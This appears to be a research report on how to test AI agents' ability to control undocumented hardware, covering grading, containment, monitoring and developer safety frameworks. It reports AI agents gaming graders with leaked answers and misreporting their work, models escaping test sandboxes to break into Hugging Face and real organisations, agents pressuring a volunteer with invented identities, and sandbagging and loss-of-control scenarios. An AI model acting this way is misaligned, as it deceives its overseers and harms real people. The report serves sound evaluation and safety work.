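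AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of the same model became the first to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The industrial sections were therefore not an absolute barrier once the model got past the ordinary ones, and the April result was not proof that a lack of industrial knowledge was holding the model back.

In the Cooling Tower range, the model starts with access to the network, no defenders are watching for it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. A single range also can't represent the variety among plants, and completing an attack in a simulation doesn't show that the model could have predicted how real pumps and pipes behave.

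AISI has since built harder targets. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a hardened range with no deliberately planted route through it. This partly answers the objection that models succeed only against weak defences. But Zero Energy simulates an enterprise network, where an attempt can fail without any physical effect. In a real plant, one wrong command could stop the machinery and alert everyone in the building.

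## How should this ability be tested?

A good test uses devices that the model can't have read about, records what help the agent had, and measures success by what the device does rather than what the agent reports. It also isolates the agent from every other system, because several agents attacked real organisations during tests in 2026. None of the tests described so far does all of this with a physical device, but together they include most of these features.

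### What a score depends on

Suppose a company announces that its agent took control of eight out of ten unfamiliar lamps. This would be far more impressive if the agent had only the lamps than if it also had owners' notes and the official app. A reader needs to know at least seven test conditions to interpret the result.

| Condition | Easier version | Harder version | What the easier version leaves untested |
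|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A manual, notes or web search | None | Working out commands instead of looking them up |
| Physical access | The agent can restart and probe the device | Network connection only | Control from a distance |
| Official application | A working app to observe | None | Writing a correct message without an example |
| Protection | Unlocked device | Signed firmware, passwords | Getting past the locks |
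| Oracle | A camera or clear replies | Little or no feedback | Noticing a wrong answer without help |
| Human help | A person redirects the agent | Nobody intervenes | Working alone |
| Time and tokens | Generous limits | Tight limits | Working quickly and cheaply |

Changing one condition at a time shows how much each matters. If an agent controls nine lamps with the app and two without it, most of its success depends on the app. For seven conditions with two versions each, this method takes eight setups, a starting setup and seven single changes, while testing every combination would take 128. Single changes can mislead when one kind of help can replace another. For example, an agent may succeed with either the app or the notes but fail completely with neither. A ninth setup that removes both would reveal this.

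The fully documented setup is worth including even though the test is about undocumented devices. Anthropic reports that laboratories and factories typically need weeks or months to set up and integrate their hardware, so a manual doesn't make a device easy to use. If an agent can't control the lamp even with the manual, its failure without the manual reveals little about its ability to reverse engineer.

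The same model can score differently depending on the feedback it gets. *EmbedAgent* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on programming small circuit boards. DeepSeek-R1's success rate rose from 55.6% to 65.1% when it was given both compiler error messages and relevant earlier material retrieved for the task. The model is old, so its scores don't matter much now, but a gap of almost ten points could easily be mistaken for a difference between two models.

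Protecting binaries can affect a model's cost as well as its score. In SRE-Bench's public test, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $6.52 per point on unprotected binaries and $22.39 per point on protected ones.

Testers should log every human intervention, including plugging in a cable, pressing a reset button and telling the agent to continue, because human help is the easiest test condition to under-report.

### Keeping the target unfamiliar

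Spence and colleagues tested how much familiarity with a target matters, using three programs that compress files. These were a new program of about 1,100 lines, a variant of the widely used public program Gzip with about 200 lines changed, and RevCompress, a large private program written for SRE-Bench. Two models tried to reverse engineer eight unprotected versions of each program.

| Program | Model | Versions fully solved | Cost | Minutes |
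|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small new program | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | 4.5 |
| Small new program | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $1.60 | 7.0 |
| Altered Gzip | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | 9.9 |
| Altered Gzip | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $2.78 | 10.8 |
| RevCompress | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 8 | $31.45 | 94.6 |
| RevCompress | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 | 97.4 |

A benchmark built from either the altered Gzip or the small new program would have ranked the two models as equals. The tie on the new program means that novelty alone doesn't make a test hard. Only RevCompress, which is both large and private, separated the models.

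The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from familiarity. RevCompress combines several modified compression methods with error correction, so it is probably harder than Gzip for someone who has seen neither. A cleaner experiment would compare RevCompress with an equally complicated public program. The result is still a strong reason not to make a test by changing a few hundred lines of a public design.

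Testers also have to keep a private target from leaking. Spence and colleagues don't release their binaries, so they run other researchers' models themselves. Their paper leaves out details that would help a future model, and where it would name an important algorithm, it names a similar one instead. They also checked that a small model, given the binaries, could recover everything the paper does reveal.

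A physical device will rarely be entirely new to the model, because manufacturing an invented chip like SRE-Bench's would be far too expensive for most tests. Testers should therefore report what was public about each layer: the chip, the software libraries, the protocol and the product. They can also ask the model about the device before giving it access. Correct details would show that the model had seen the information, but failing to recall them wouldn't prove that it hadn't.

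### Emulated, simulated and real devices

A simulation can go further than an emulator and imitate the physical result of a command, such as light falling on a desk.

| Target | What a success shows | What the test can miss | Effect of a bad mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated device | The agent understood the firmware and its commands | Physical effects, and any behaviour the emulator lacks | A restart |
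| Simulated device and surroundings | The commands had the right effect in the model | Noise, delay, wear and anything else the model leaves out | A restart |
| Real device | The agent controlled this device | Whether the method works on other devices | Possible permanent damage |

Emulators and simulators suit large tests because thousands of runs can start from the same state. SRE-Bench's emulator imitates the chip's memory, peripherals and interrupts. It also gives the chip a new secret each session so that an agent can't reuse most of an earlier solution.

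A simulator also lets the grader examine the hardware directly. Earlier tests of programming for small devices often checked the text that a program sent back, but Xu, Cao and colleagues point out that a program can send plausible text while the hardware does the wrong thing. Their benchmark, EmbedBench, checks the virtual lights, motors and displays instead. In one task, a display has to start at 0 and go up by 3 with each button press, showing only the last digit. The grader checks it after one, two, three and twenty presses. Three presses only reach 9, so only the twenty-press check shows whether the program handles larger numbers. EmbedBench gives models the circuit or has them design it, so it doesn't test reverse engineering, but a test of undocumented devices could use the same kind of grader.

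Real devices are necessary because a simulator contains only what its designers thought of. Before using a real robot dog in Project Fetch, Anthropic used simulations to check whether Claude could train a controller for a four-legged robot. Real runs are slow, though, and a small number of them proves less than it seems to. An agent that succeeds 74% of the time would still succeed in all ten runs of a ten-run test about once in 20 tests (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Rare damage is even harder to rule out, because a tester needs about 300 runs without an accident to be 95% confident that accidents happen in fewer than 1% of runs.

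A sensible compromise is to run most attempts in emulation and repeat a sample on real devices. If success rates differ a lot, the emulator is probably missing something important.

Repeating a test on ten copies of one lamp measures how reliably an agent handles that design. Testing whether it can handle unfamiliar devices in general requires new designs.

### Grading the result

A single pass-or-fail result doesn't show how far an agent got. At maximum effort in the unrestricted test, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 55.8% of SRE-Bench's binaries but completed 83.9% of the individual tasks. Partial credit is especially useful when no agent can yet do the whole job, because it shows progress where pass-or-fail scoring would record only failures.

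A test should report how many runs reached each stage, because very different results can produce the same average score. An average of three out of six could mean that every run stopped halfway, or that half of them succeeded completely and the rest achieved nothing. Nearly half of each public model's SRE-Bench scores were either zero or the maximum. For the lamp, the stages could be the five levels from Identify to Adapt, each graded separately.

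A test should penalize damage with more than a partial deduction. In SRE-Bench's malware domain, an agent that changes anything that was there before the infection scores zero, so agents can't score well by deleting everything. A hardware test could also give a zero when an agent breaks the device. It should count those cases separately, because a broken device is more serious than an ordinary failure.

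The agent must not have access to the grader. If it could see its score after each guess, it could keep guessing until the score went up. SRE-Bench therefore gives no scores during a run, and the firmware domain keeps its scoring code in the emulator instead of the firmware the agent studies. The agent can still see the device's replies, such as the lamp's light, because a real investigator would see them too.

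An agent can easily get around a test, as the security company Quarkslab found. Quarkslab gave Claude agents 80 minutes to recover hidden text from protected programs, a task that took them about 45 minutes on average at the time. The researchers had accidentally left the answers in one agent's workspace. That agent found them, returned the correct text and described a decryption it had never carried out.

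In a separate Quarkslab experiment, an agent had to get a server to accept a forged request from a phone app. It failed repeatedly because the request depended on information that only the server had. Then it noticed that the server was running in a container (a separate software environment) on the same computer, and read the answer from there. A real intruder might well do the same, but the agent's success did not show whether it could analyse the app.

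Some agents also submitted programs that misrepresented their work. One program was described as emulating the protected code, but it contained no emulator and only printed the answer, which the agent had found by real analysis. Other agents presented a stored answer as a verified result without analysing the binary properly. A grader who checked only the final text would have passed them all. Quarkslab calls the work exploratory and gives no rates, so it doesn't show how common this is.

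A stronger check is to run the agent's finished program on a second device with different secrets after the agent has stopped, so that a stored answer will fail. Someone should also read a sample of the transcripts, since Quarkslab's agents wrote equally confident reports whether their conclusions were right or invented.

### Comparing agents with people

A success rate is more informative when readers know how long the same tasks take people. One way to combine the two is a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a chosen probability. Length is measured by the time a human expert needs, which may be very different from the time the model takes.

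AISI measures models' time horizons on cybersecurity tasks, including reverse engineering. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of how long the rest would take. It then measured how often each model solved tasks of different lengths and estimated the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Newer models have beaten that trend.

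The result depends on the token limit. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. It allows up to 100 million on its simulated networks, and finds that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. The lower limit makes models look weaker than they are, but without it they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

Even with the limit, AISI's tasks had become too easy by May 2026. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. When models do this well, the test can show that their horizons are long but can't measure them.

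Expert estimates take less work to collect than timed attempts, but they can be too high or too low. This would be a particular problem with undocumented devices, because even an expert may not know in advance which step will take a week. Testers should time experts on at least some devices and compare the results with their estimates. The experts need the same notes, tools and access as the agent. Testers should also record working time separately from time spent waiting for parts or restarts.

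Teams of people with AI provide another baseline. In Project Fetch, comparing the two teams measured uplift, while Claude's later solo run showed how much an agent could do without people. A test with novices would best show whether AI lets people do something they couldn't do before, but it would need many more than two teams.

### Several attempts at the same task

Many tests let an agent try each task more than once. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

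pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 88.0% of its single attempts at SRE-Bench without restrictions. If attempts were independent, at least one of four would succeed on 99.98% of the binaries (1 − 0.12^4), but the observed figure was 99.2%. Although the gap is small, the full results show that failures cluster on particular binaries.

| Successful attempts out of four | Binaries expected if all were equally hard | Binaries observed |
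|---|---|---|
| 4 | 157 | 191 |
| 3 | 86 | 33 |
| 2 | 18 | 23 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 13 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 2 |

If all the binaries were equally hard for GPT-6 Astra, we would expect fewer that it always solved and fewer that it rarely or never solved. Some binaries are probably much harder for it than others, so if it fails on a binary once, it is more likely to fail on that binary again.

Clustering is much stronger for weaker models. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 55.8% of single attempts, which would give 96.2% within four attempts if the binaries were equally hard, but it solved only 68.7%. For Claude Mythos 5.1, the same formula gives 95.5%, but it solved only 61.8%. Calculating pass@4 from a single-attempt score would badly overestimate these models.

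Even an accurately measured pass@4 can overstate what an agent can do in practice, because someone still has to pick out the right answer. If GPT-6 Astra had picked one of its four answers at random, it would have been right 88.0% of the time, the same as with a single attempt. Spence and colleagues suggest making the agent choose one answer before the grader checks any of them, but they haven't yet tested this.

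Sometimes an agent can easily tell which attempt worked, as when one of four messages turns on a lamp. It can't do this if the effect is invisible, and it may not get four attempts if the device locks after the first mistake. For unattended work, the most relevant figure may be how often every attempt succeeds. GPT-6 Astra solved 191 of the 262 binaries (72.9%) on all four attempts. The appropriate score from this experiment could therefore be 73%, 88% or 99%, depending on how the agent will be used.

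### The cost of a solved task

A model with a high price per attempt can still be cheap if it usually succeeds. Dividing the average cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the cost of each solved task. In SRE-Bench's public test, the results for the two best models were:

- GPT-6 Astra: $13.50 / 0.823 = about $16
- GPT-5.6 Sol: $42.50 / 0.315 = about $135

These figures include only runs the researchers could grade. GPT-6 Astra's figure rises to about $18, excluding the firmware binaries, when the money spent on refused and unfinished runs is included. The calculation also assumes that recognising a correct answer costs nothing.

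The $135 figure is also not the expected cost of solving any particular binary with GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures cluster, so repeated attempts might solve an easy binary immediately and never solve a hard one. Cost per solved binary can also be misleading when comparing models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about 50 cents per attempt and solved two of 262 binaries, or about $65 per solved binary. That is less than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's figure, even though GPT-5.6 Sol solved 80 binaries.

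With real hardware, the cost should also include equipment, replacements for broken devices and the time of anyone who helped.

Reasoning effort affects both how many tokens a model uses and how often it succeeds. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra solved 72.2% of binaries per attempt and wrote about 34,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort solved 55.8% and wrote about 242,000. A test that gave both models the same small token limit would measure efficiency as much as ability. Results at several limits are more useful because they show whether a model has stopped improving or has only run out of tokens.

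### When refusals hide an ability

GPT-6 Astra has no graded public runs on firmware, but without safeguards it took full control of the emulated chip every time. Someone who counted the missing results as failures would wrongly conclude that it can't do any of the firmware tasks.

Leaving refusals out can also distort a score, because they don't occur at random. GPT-6 Astra had no graded public runs in the game domain, its weakest in the unrestricted test, so its public score of 82.3% doesn't cover the tasks it does worst on.

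Testers should report results both with and without safeguards, and count refusals separately from failures. Results without safeguards are closer to what someone could do after bypassing the safeguards. Getting these results requires running a capable model with some of its protections removed, so containment is essential.

### Keeping the agent inside the test

OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that several of its models had escaped an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Quarkslab, the models had inferred that the solutions to their test were stored there. Quarkslab's own agent had taken a similar shortcut but stayed on the researchers' computer.

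Just over a week later, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own (Fortune, 2026). *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside test company had left the connection open. In one case, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company when it couldn't reach the invented target.

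The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped, but only after breaking into a system.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

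AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, in which agents were deliberately given internet access and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Seventeen of the actions involved Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

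Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic at first described its July incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it gave more weight to the models' behaviour, including their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Both explanations matter to a tester, because a sealed network would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but OpenAI's models found a way out of one.

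Some of AISI's prompts also contributed to the misbehavior by wrongly leading the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within its rules, although agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. Checking that a task is solvable therefore makes a test safer as well as fairer.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside testers. By default, the test environment should connect to nothing except the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming the model has no access. During the run, a monitor should watch for violations and, if it detects one, alert a person and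 end the exercise.

A hardware test gives an agent additional ways to reach systems outside the test. A lamp may connect to its maker's server, and the agent's radio adapter may reach the neighbours' devices. Testers can use purpose-built devices so that they control the server as well as the device, and a shielded enclosure can block the radio signals. If the agent needs chip manuals, testers can give it saved copies instead of a web connection.

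The machine also needs limits that the agent can't change through software, such as a fuse, a mechanical stop or a power switch operated by a person. Testers should restore the original firmware and settings after each run and keep spare devices, so that damage in one run doesn't affect the next.

### A specification

The following design combines these published practices with the five levels of achievement.

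| Part of the test | Specification |
|---|---|
| Devices | Twenty purpose-built designs with new firmware and private protocols, none adapted from a public product |
| Solvability | For every setup, the designers' own program reaches each level within the rules |
| Setups | One starting setup, seven that each change a single condition, and one without notes or an official app |
| Attempts | Four per device and setup, with no memory of earlier attempts |
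| Budget | The same limits on tokens, time and device commands for every model, with results at several token limits |
| Identify and Read | The grader compares the agent's answers with the true model and with an independent sensor |
| Command and Control | The device performs one chosen action, then holds a chosen result while conditions vary |
| Adapt | The testers change the commands partway through, and the agent has to regain control |
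| Grader | It runs outside the agent's reach, gives no scores and tries the finished program on a second device with new secrets |
| Real hardware | The testers repeat a sample of the emulated runs on physical devices and record all damage |
| People | Experts work on some devices under the same conditions, and novices work with and without AI |
| Safeguards | The testers report results with and without them, and count refusals separately |
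| Containment | No internet, shielded radios, explicit limits, a live monitor and an independent power switch |
| Results | Number of successes out of four for every device, the share at each level, total cost and every human intervention |

This comes to 720 emulated attempts per model. The unrestricted SRE-Bench runs cost about $566,000 for 16,768 attempts, or $34 each, so 720 would cost roughly $24,000. Building the devices would cost much more. At SRE-Bench's rate of about 5,000 expert hours for 19 programs, twenty designs would take about 5,300 hours before anyone built a physical copy. If the designs leaked, testers would have to redo most of that work.

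## When would a test result point to a serious risk?

An agent that switches on an unfamiliar lamp in a laboratory shows skill but endangers nobody. The result becomes worrying if the agent can repeat it on many new designs, cheaply and without help, and if similar skill would work on machines that can hurt people. The risk also depends on things the test can't measure, including who has access to those machines, how well their owners protect them, and what the person or AI system using the skill wants.

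### Misuse and loss of control

People could use AI to interfere with physical systems, or an AI system could gain physical means of acting against its overseers' wishes. These threats require different evidence.

| | People misusing AI | AI acting against its overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Level that matters most | Command to stop a machine, Control to produce a chosen result | Adapt, because the overseers will try to stop it |
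| Access | A route to somebody else's device | Tools or a network connection that the agent has for other work |
| Intent | A person who wants to do harm | A tendency to exceed its limits in pursuit of a goal |
| Scale | Many devices, or one that many people depend on | Devices that help the system avoid or resist correction |
| Weak defences | Missing passwords, unrepaired flaws | Overseers who don't notice, or can't switch it off |

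For misuse, the kind of machine matters as much as the level. Command over a dam could be more serious than perfect Control over a thousand lamps. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, gives dams, wastewater treatment and traffic control as examples of systems that can harm people or property.

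The ability to work out undocumented interfaces matters most where people rely on an agent not knowing how to control a device. For example, an office might let an agent manage files on the same network as its heating controls, assuming it can't control the heating without a driver. A strong test result would show that this assumption is unsafe. Elsewhere, an AI system acting against its overseers might not need this ability, since companies already connect agents to robots and laboratory equipment through ordinary drivers.

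An agent might use a device because it was useful for the task, without wanting power over machines. In the July 2026 incidents, models similarly broke into real organisations' systems while pursuing narrow test goals. However, those incidents all took place in software, so they are evidence that models sometimes exceed their limits, but not that they seek out hardware.

### Has variety protected devices?

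Devices come in many models, and until recently an expert had to study each model's private interface separately. This may have been an accidental defence, since few people would spend months on a product that hardly anyone owns.

A simple calculation shows when it would work. Let F be the one-time cost of working out a model's interface, v the cost of reaching and using each device, and b what each device is worth to the person doing this. If b is greater than v, the effort pays only when the number of reachable devices, n, satisfies

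n > F / (b − v)

In this invented example, each device is worth $5.

| Cost of studying the model (F) | Cost per device (v) | Devices needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $3 | 30,000 |
| $600 | $3 | 300 |
| $600 | $6 | No number is enough |

When the cost of study falls by a factor of 100, device models with only a few hundred reachable units become worthwhile targets. Variety therefore protected mainly unpopular products, and mainly from people who wanted to make money. It protected a single valuable target much less, because a government may pay for months of study to reach one plant, as the TRITON attackers apparently did. It did not protect the American controllers that accepted connections from the vendor's ordinary software. Products are also less varied than they look, since makers reuse chips and code.

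F has clearly fallen for some devices, such as the AirPort routers, where the estimate went from months of human work to days. Humphries argues that models have made hypotheses easy to produce, so most of the remaining work is finding out which one is right, and that often requires a real device. A lamp to test on costs very little, but a large industrial machine costs far more, and nobody can buy a second copy of a particular water plant to practise on.

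The last row of the table shows why access and authority matter more as devices become easier to study. A firewall or a password adds work for every device, and easier firmware analysis doesn't reduce that work. This protection depends on each device having its own secret. If a maker puts the same key in every lamp, someone who extracts it once can use it on all of them.

Detection and repair reduce what an attacker can gain from studying a device. An owner who notices strange behaviour can disconnect the device, and a maker that fixes the flaw can make the study worthless. Makers also benefit from a lower F, because they can have agents examine every product they sell, including those that never justified an expert's time. Discontinued devices are the exception because no maker is repairing them. They often have few remaining users, which used to make them poor targets.

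Having to study each product separately still slows down anyone who wants to affect many different products at once. But agents can do those studies in parallel, so the delay depends increasingly on money and test equipment, and less on the number of experts.

### The benefits

The same calculation applies to repair. Suppose a discontinued lamp is worth $30 to each owner if it works again, and sharing the replacement software costs nothing. A $60,000 study breaks even at 2,000 owners, and a $600 study at 20.

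Humphries gives several examples of working hardware that lost functions when a company withdrew support. Spotify discontinued its $90 Car Thing, a music controller for cars, five months after launch and later disabled every unit. Nest shut down the service behind its $299 Revolv home hub, and all the hubs stopped working. When Belkin ended support for its Wemo products, owners could no longer control them through the app. An agent that recovered the private protocols of such devices could keep some of them usable for years longer.

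It could also connect products whose makers never intended them to work together, and help owners find security flaws in equipment they depend on. Anthropic lists search and rescue and disaster response among the legitimate uses of the person-tracking skills it tested with a drone.

Making a device's commands easier to learn helps owners sooner than intruders. Owners already have the device, usually know its password, and can press the reset button when something goes wrong, while intruders still have to gain access.

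The advantage disappears when a device obeys only its maker's server, because the owner then lacks authority too. Humphries proposes that makers who end support should leave a local way to operate the device, release what people need to replace its software, or transfer trust to a controller the owner chooses. They wouldn't have to run free services forever or reveal shared secrets. The proposal also needn't weaken security, because each owner could receive a key that works on only one device, and sensitive changes could require someone to be physically present.

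### What the safety frameworks cover

The large AI developers publish frameworks that set out which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. None of the three frameworks below has a threshold for controlling hardware.

| Framework | Date | Closest wording | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | "energy, robotics, weapons development, and AI itself" | Fields where AI might automate research |
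| OpenAI, version 2 | April 15, 2025 | "hacking military or industrial systems" | A possible result of Critical cyber capability |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | "high impact cyber attacks" | Misuse that could cause severe harm |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. Robotics appears only as an example of a field in which AI might replace large teams of top researchers, so a model could operate every robot in a warehouse without meeting the automated research threshold. For now, Anthropic evaluates that threshold only for AI research.

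The misalignment threshold is more relevant here. It covers AI systems that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects it to apply first to AI working inside AI companies. Physical equipment could count as a sensitive asset, but the policy doesn't mention it.

In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that if its models approached the threshold for automated AI research, it would also need to monitor their skill with robots and other hardware. Its July 2026 policy does not require this monitoring, although Anthropic has continued to publish tests with robots and drones. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks either.

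OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. Each has a High threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which requires them even during development. In the cybersecurity category, a model at the Critical level might help one person attack industrial systems. The biological category refers to physical equipment more directly. A model is Critical there if, once "connected to tools and equipment", it could produce a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

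The framework also lists research categories, which OpenAI studies but doesn't yet treat as triggers for safeguards on their own. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* has a heading for loss of control. OpenAI (2026) published that document on May 28 to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU, and said the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

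Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety framework on August 18 because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers hardware control only indirectly, through cyber misuse and a level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level when Google DeepMind can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. The definition includes the "ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting". An agent that found and operated a device on its network that it wasn't assigned would be showing this ability.

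### Does hardware need its own threshold?

Hardware control can reasonably be treated as part of cyber capability. An agent needs much the same skills to analyse a lamp's firmware as any other binary, and an intruder usually reaches both over a network. The safeguards also overlap, since restricting who can use a model for reverse engineering would restrict work on both lamps and servers. Astra already falls under OpenAI's strictest cyber rules, so a hardware threshold might have added little in its case.

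But this works only if the developer has a cyber threshold, and Anthropic's policy doesn't include one. A cyber test can also end too early, as SRE-Bench does by stopping at an emulated chip. A threshold based only on such tests would not distinguish a model that can take over a controller from one that can also operate the machinery connected to it.

Physical systems may also be slower to defend. Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strong protection against theft for models that reach its cyber level, partly because of "the potential for automated cyber-defense and social adaptation". This is reasonable for software that updates itself overnight, but less convincing for a pump controller that its owner can update only by stopping the plant, or a household device whose maker has gone out of business. Restoring a backup also can't repair physical damage, such as a broken compressor.

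Anthropic's warning about abrupt improvement may be another reason for a separate threshold. A job that requires several steps can seem out of reach until the last weak step improves. Suppose a job has five independent steps, and an agent succeeds at four of them 95% of the time but at the fifth only 10% of the time. Improving the fifth step to 90% would raise the agent's success rate on the whole job from about 8% to about 73%.

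Anthropic makes a similar point about its drone tests. Andon Labs scored each sub-task separately, so the results showed gradual progress that would otherwise have looked like a sudden jump. This is a strong argument for measuring the steps of hardware control, but testers can do that without a separate threshold.

OpenAI's framework can help decide whether a test result points to a serious risk. Under it, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The verdicts below are this report's analysis, not OpenAI's.

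| Criterion | Does hardware control meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible: a causal path leads to severe harm | Yes, through industrial systems, if someone also has access |
| Measurable: tests can track the capability | Partly, since no published test covers unfamiliar physical devices well |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Possible, but far beyond the known cases |
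| Net new: impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Probably, because of the lower cost per device model |
| Immediate or impossible to remedy | Often, because physical damage can happen at once |

It is unclear whether hardware control meets the criteria for measurement and severity, so it fits OpenAI's description of a research category, which needs better tests and threat models before it can trigger safeguards by itself. Developers could count misuse under a cyber threshold and report physical results separately. They could cover the other threat under misalignment and also assume that an agent can use any device it can reach.

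A separate threshold would make more sense if models reached Control on unfamiliar physical devices in tests but fell short of the cyber thresholds, because the cyber tests would then be missing something important.

### Concern, warning and alarm

None of the three frameworks grades evidence about hardware. The following scheme is a proposal, and its boundaries are matters of judgement.

| | Evidence about misuse | Evidence about loss of control | Reasonable response |
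|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | With firmware or an official app to study, the agent reaches Command on several unfamiliar devices | The agent has this skill, and similar models have exceeded their limits in software | Test with less help, and report hardware results separately |
| Warning | Without notes, an app or human help, it reaches Control on most new physical designs, or enables novices to do so | In a test, it uses a device that nobody assigned to it, or conceals that it can | Restrict the ability to vetted users, and keep agents off networks with important equipment |
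| Alarm | It does this over a network, on protected devices of many unrelated designs, at low cost | It reaches Adapt, keeping control of such a device while testers try to stop it | Hold back release and internal use with tools until outside reviewers accept the safeguards |

Published results already justify concern in both columns. Strong models can recover private protocols from binaries, Claude has altered the firmware of real accessories, and agents have gone beyond their instructions in software. Nobody has published a test that could establish whether any model has reached the warning level, so the lack of a warning is not much reassurance.

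One well-documented success at the alarm level would prove that the ability exists, even if the agent failed nine other times, but one failure proves very little because the agent may have had poor tools or too small a budget. A model might also hold back, which OpenAI's framework calls sandbagging. One of the framework's responses is to assume the highest ability that the evidence allows.

The best results also give early warning of reliable success. If hardware control follows the pattern of the drone tests, a developer that waits for reliable success before acting would lose roughly half a year of preparation.

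According to Constantin, OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face and so wasn't monitoring it. A developer should therefore set its warning level well below the level where it expects danger. Google DeepMind does something similar with alert thresholds, which aim to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

### Defences that don't rely on secrecy

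Makers should now assume that outsiders will learn their devices' commands. Keeping a lamp's protocol private was never strong protection, and it is getting weaker. Giving each device its own key, checking signatures properly and removing leftover test commands all still protect a device when an agent knows the whole protocol. A thermal fuse does too, because it cuts the power to an overheated part whatever the firmware is doing.

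The CISA guidance reports that operators of industrial plants typically use language models in the business network, potentially on data exported from the control network. If data can only flow out of the control network, the model can analyse the plant but not command it. The guidance also warns that collecting operational data in one place can help attackers produce a more targeted effect, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. They would need that skill most if a person or an AI system took over the controls.

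AI developers can monitor the agents themselves. OpenAI's new system checks every token that a model processes, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and uses about 20% more computing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra as the reasons for stronger safeguards. OpenAI now requires the system for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its most capable models.

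A response within thirty minutes may be fast enough to interrupt a long software attack, but it is too slow for machinery. Claude Opus 4.7 finished its timed tasks with the robot dog in less than half that time, and a motor can do damage in seconds. An agent with physical tools therefore needs limits on the device itself as well as monitoring of what the agent writes.

People may also be tempted to remove safeguards once the agent seems reliable. Anthropic expects "real pressure to treat human oversight as a cost" once models are capable and reliable enough. Programmers used to approve nearly every step a coding agent took, but within months they were letting agents work alone for long periods. The same habit would be riskier with machines, where mistakes are often harder to undo than a bad change to code.

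### What evaluators should publish

Readers need enough information to judge the risk, but they rarely need instructions for controlling a particular product. Evaluators can publish the level the agent reached, the test conditions, the cost, the human help and the number of failures. They should withhold working commands, keys and the details of unrepaired flaws, and keep full transcripts private because an agent's notes may contain all of these.

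Anthropic's policy on redacting its risk reports is a reasonable one to follow. The company may remove information that people could exploit to cause harm, but it must acknowledge each redaction and aims to explain the reason briefly. Outside reviewers must see a nearly complete version if the redactions would prevent readers from assessing the conclusions and the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A hardware evaluation could use the same arrangement without waiting for that threshold.

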